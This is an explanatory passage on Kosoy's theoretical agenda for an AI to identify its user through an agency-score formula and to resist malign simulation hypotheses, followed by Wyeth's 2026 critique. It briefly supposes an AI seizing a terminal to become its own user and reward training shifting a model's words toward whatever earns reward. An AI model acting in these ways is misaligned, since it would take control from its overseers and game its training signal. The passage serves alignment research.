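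The AI studies the user's program as it was before the AI had any influence on it, so it gains nothing by changing the user. This serves the same purpose as the counterfactual agent's default policy. But the AI treats whichever agent fits the description as its user, so the designers have to make sure that nobody else is in the room. Kosoy compares failing to do this to *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter.

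The second step has a proposed formula. For a policy π, the agency score is the maximum, over utility functions U and universal machines M, of

min K(π′) − K(U, M),

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. A policy scores highly if a short description of its goal and beliefs accounts for behaviour that no short policy could match. Suppose the gardener's goal and beliefs take 300 bits, and every policy that looks after the plants equally well takes at least 800. The gardener then scores at least 500.

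The formula offers an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that simplicity can't separate a person's goals from the person's mistakes. One of their rival explanations gave a reward of 1 for whatever the gardener does. That reward function takes about as many bits to describe as the gardener's whole policy, so it can't score much above 0. Another explanation was that the gardener wants dead plants, but a very short policy of never watering would kill them more reliably, so this also scores badly. The formula gives these explanations low scores by assuming that agents tend to succeed at what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had called for.

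Kosoy expects the formula to identify a utility function almost exactly only as the score grows without limit, but a person with such a score would already be acting perfectly and wouldn't need help. At lower scores, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Readers also found counterexamples to Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function almost uniquely. In one, two utility functions differ only after an action that the agent never takes. Another reader pointed out that a program that finds the best action by brute force is short, so a very capable agent might get a low score. Kosoy agreed and regards this version as a toy; a realistic one would use a measure that also counts running time.

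### Resisting malign hypotheses

Physicalist hypotheses do not privilege any agent's sensors, which removes the advantage malign hypotheses have with AIXI. Kosoy also wants to ensure that the AI never believes in a simulation that its user would reject. The argument relies on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

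Suppose simulators want to deceive a powerful agent called Alice, who often sees a less important agent called Bob. To simulate what Alice sees, they must also simulate Bob. If Bob is a physicalist, he counts that simulated Bob as himself, so he considers the simulation about as likely as Alice does. AIXI-like agents would each take seriously only the simulations aimed at their own sensors, so their beliefs could differ greatly.

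The simulators might need only a crude copy of Bob that the real Bob wouldn't recognise as himself. Kosoy replies that the copy must be good enough to fool Alice, and that the measure of agency could allow for rough copies. It's also unclear whether a human user reasons like a physicalist. If not, the conjecture wouldn't show that the AI's beliefs stay close to the user's.

### The dispute in 2026

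Wyeth (2026), in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, doubts that anyone can write down the relationship an AI should have with its user. Even writing a formula that identifies the user is very hard. If the formula is "whoever has access to this terminal", the machine might seize the terminal and become its own user. Humans also don't fit any simple mathematical definition of an agent, and Wyeth expects a superintelligence with a mistaken definition to be dangerously unpredictable. The most compact way to specify a person's preferences would be to point a brain scanner at them, but Wyeth thinks scanning technology is at least decades behind AI.

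Kosoy's causal loop identifies the user more specifically than access to a terminal does. It also concerns only the AI's first moments, so seizing the terminal later wouldn't change who the user is. But it still relies on the measure of agency to recognise a human, so the objection about imperfect agents applies in full. In the comments on *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a reader suggested that language models can already refer to people in ordinary words, which are far shorter than formulas. The reply was that training such a model with rewards may shift the meaning of its words towards whatever earns more reward.

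Wyeth also observes that very few people understand the assumptions of computational superimitation well enough to question them, and hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy hopes to build one on this basis eventually, but only after developing the theory much further and testing its assumptions on small models. Kosoy would go ahead before completing even stronger validation only if other projects were about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. Kosoy would support a worldwide moratorium that also applied to this project, but doesn't promise to wait for academics to agree if there isn't one.
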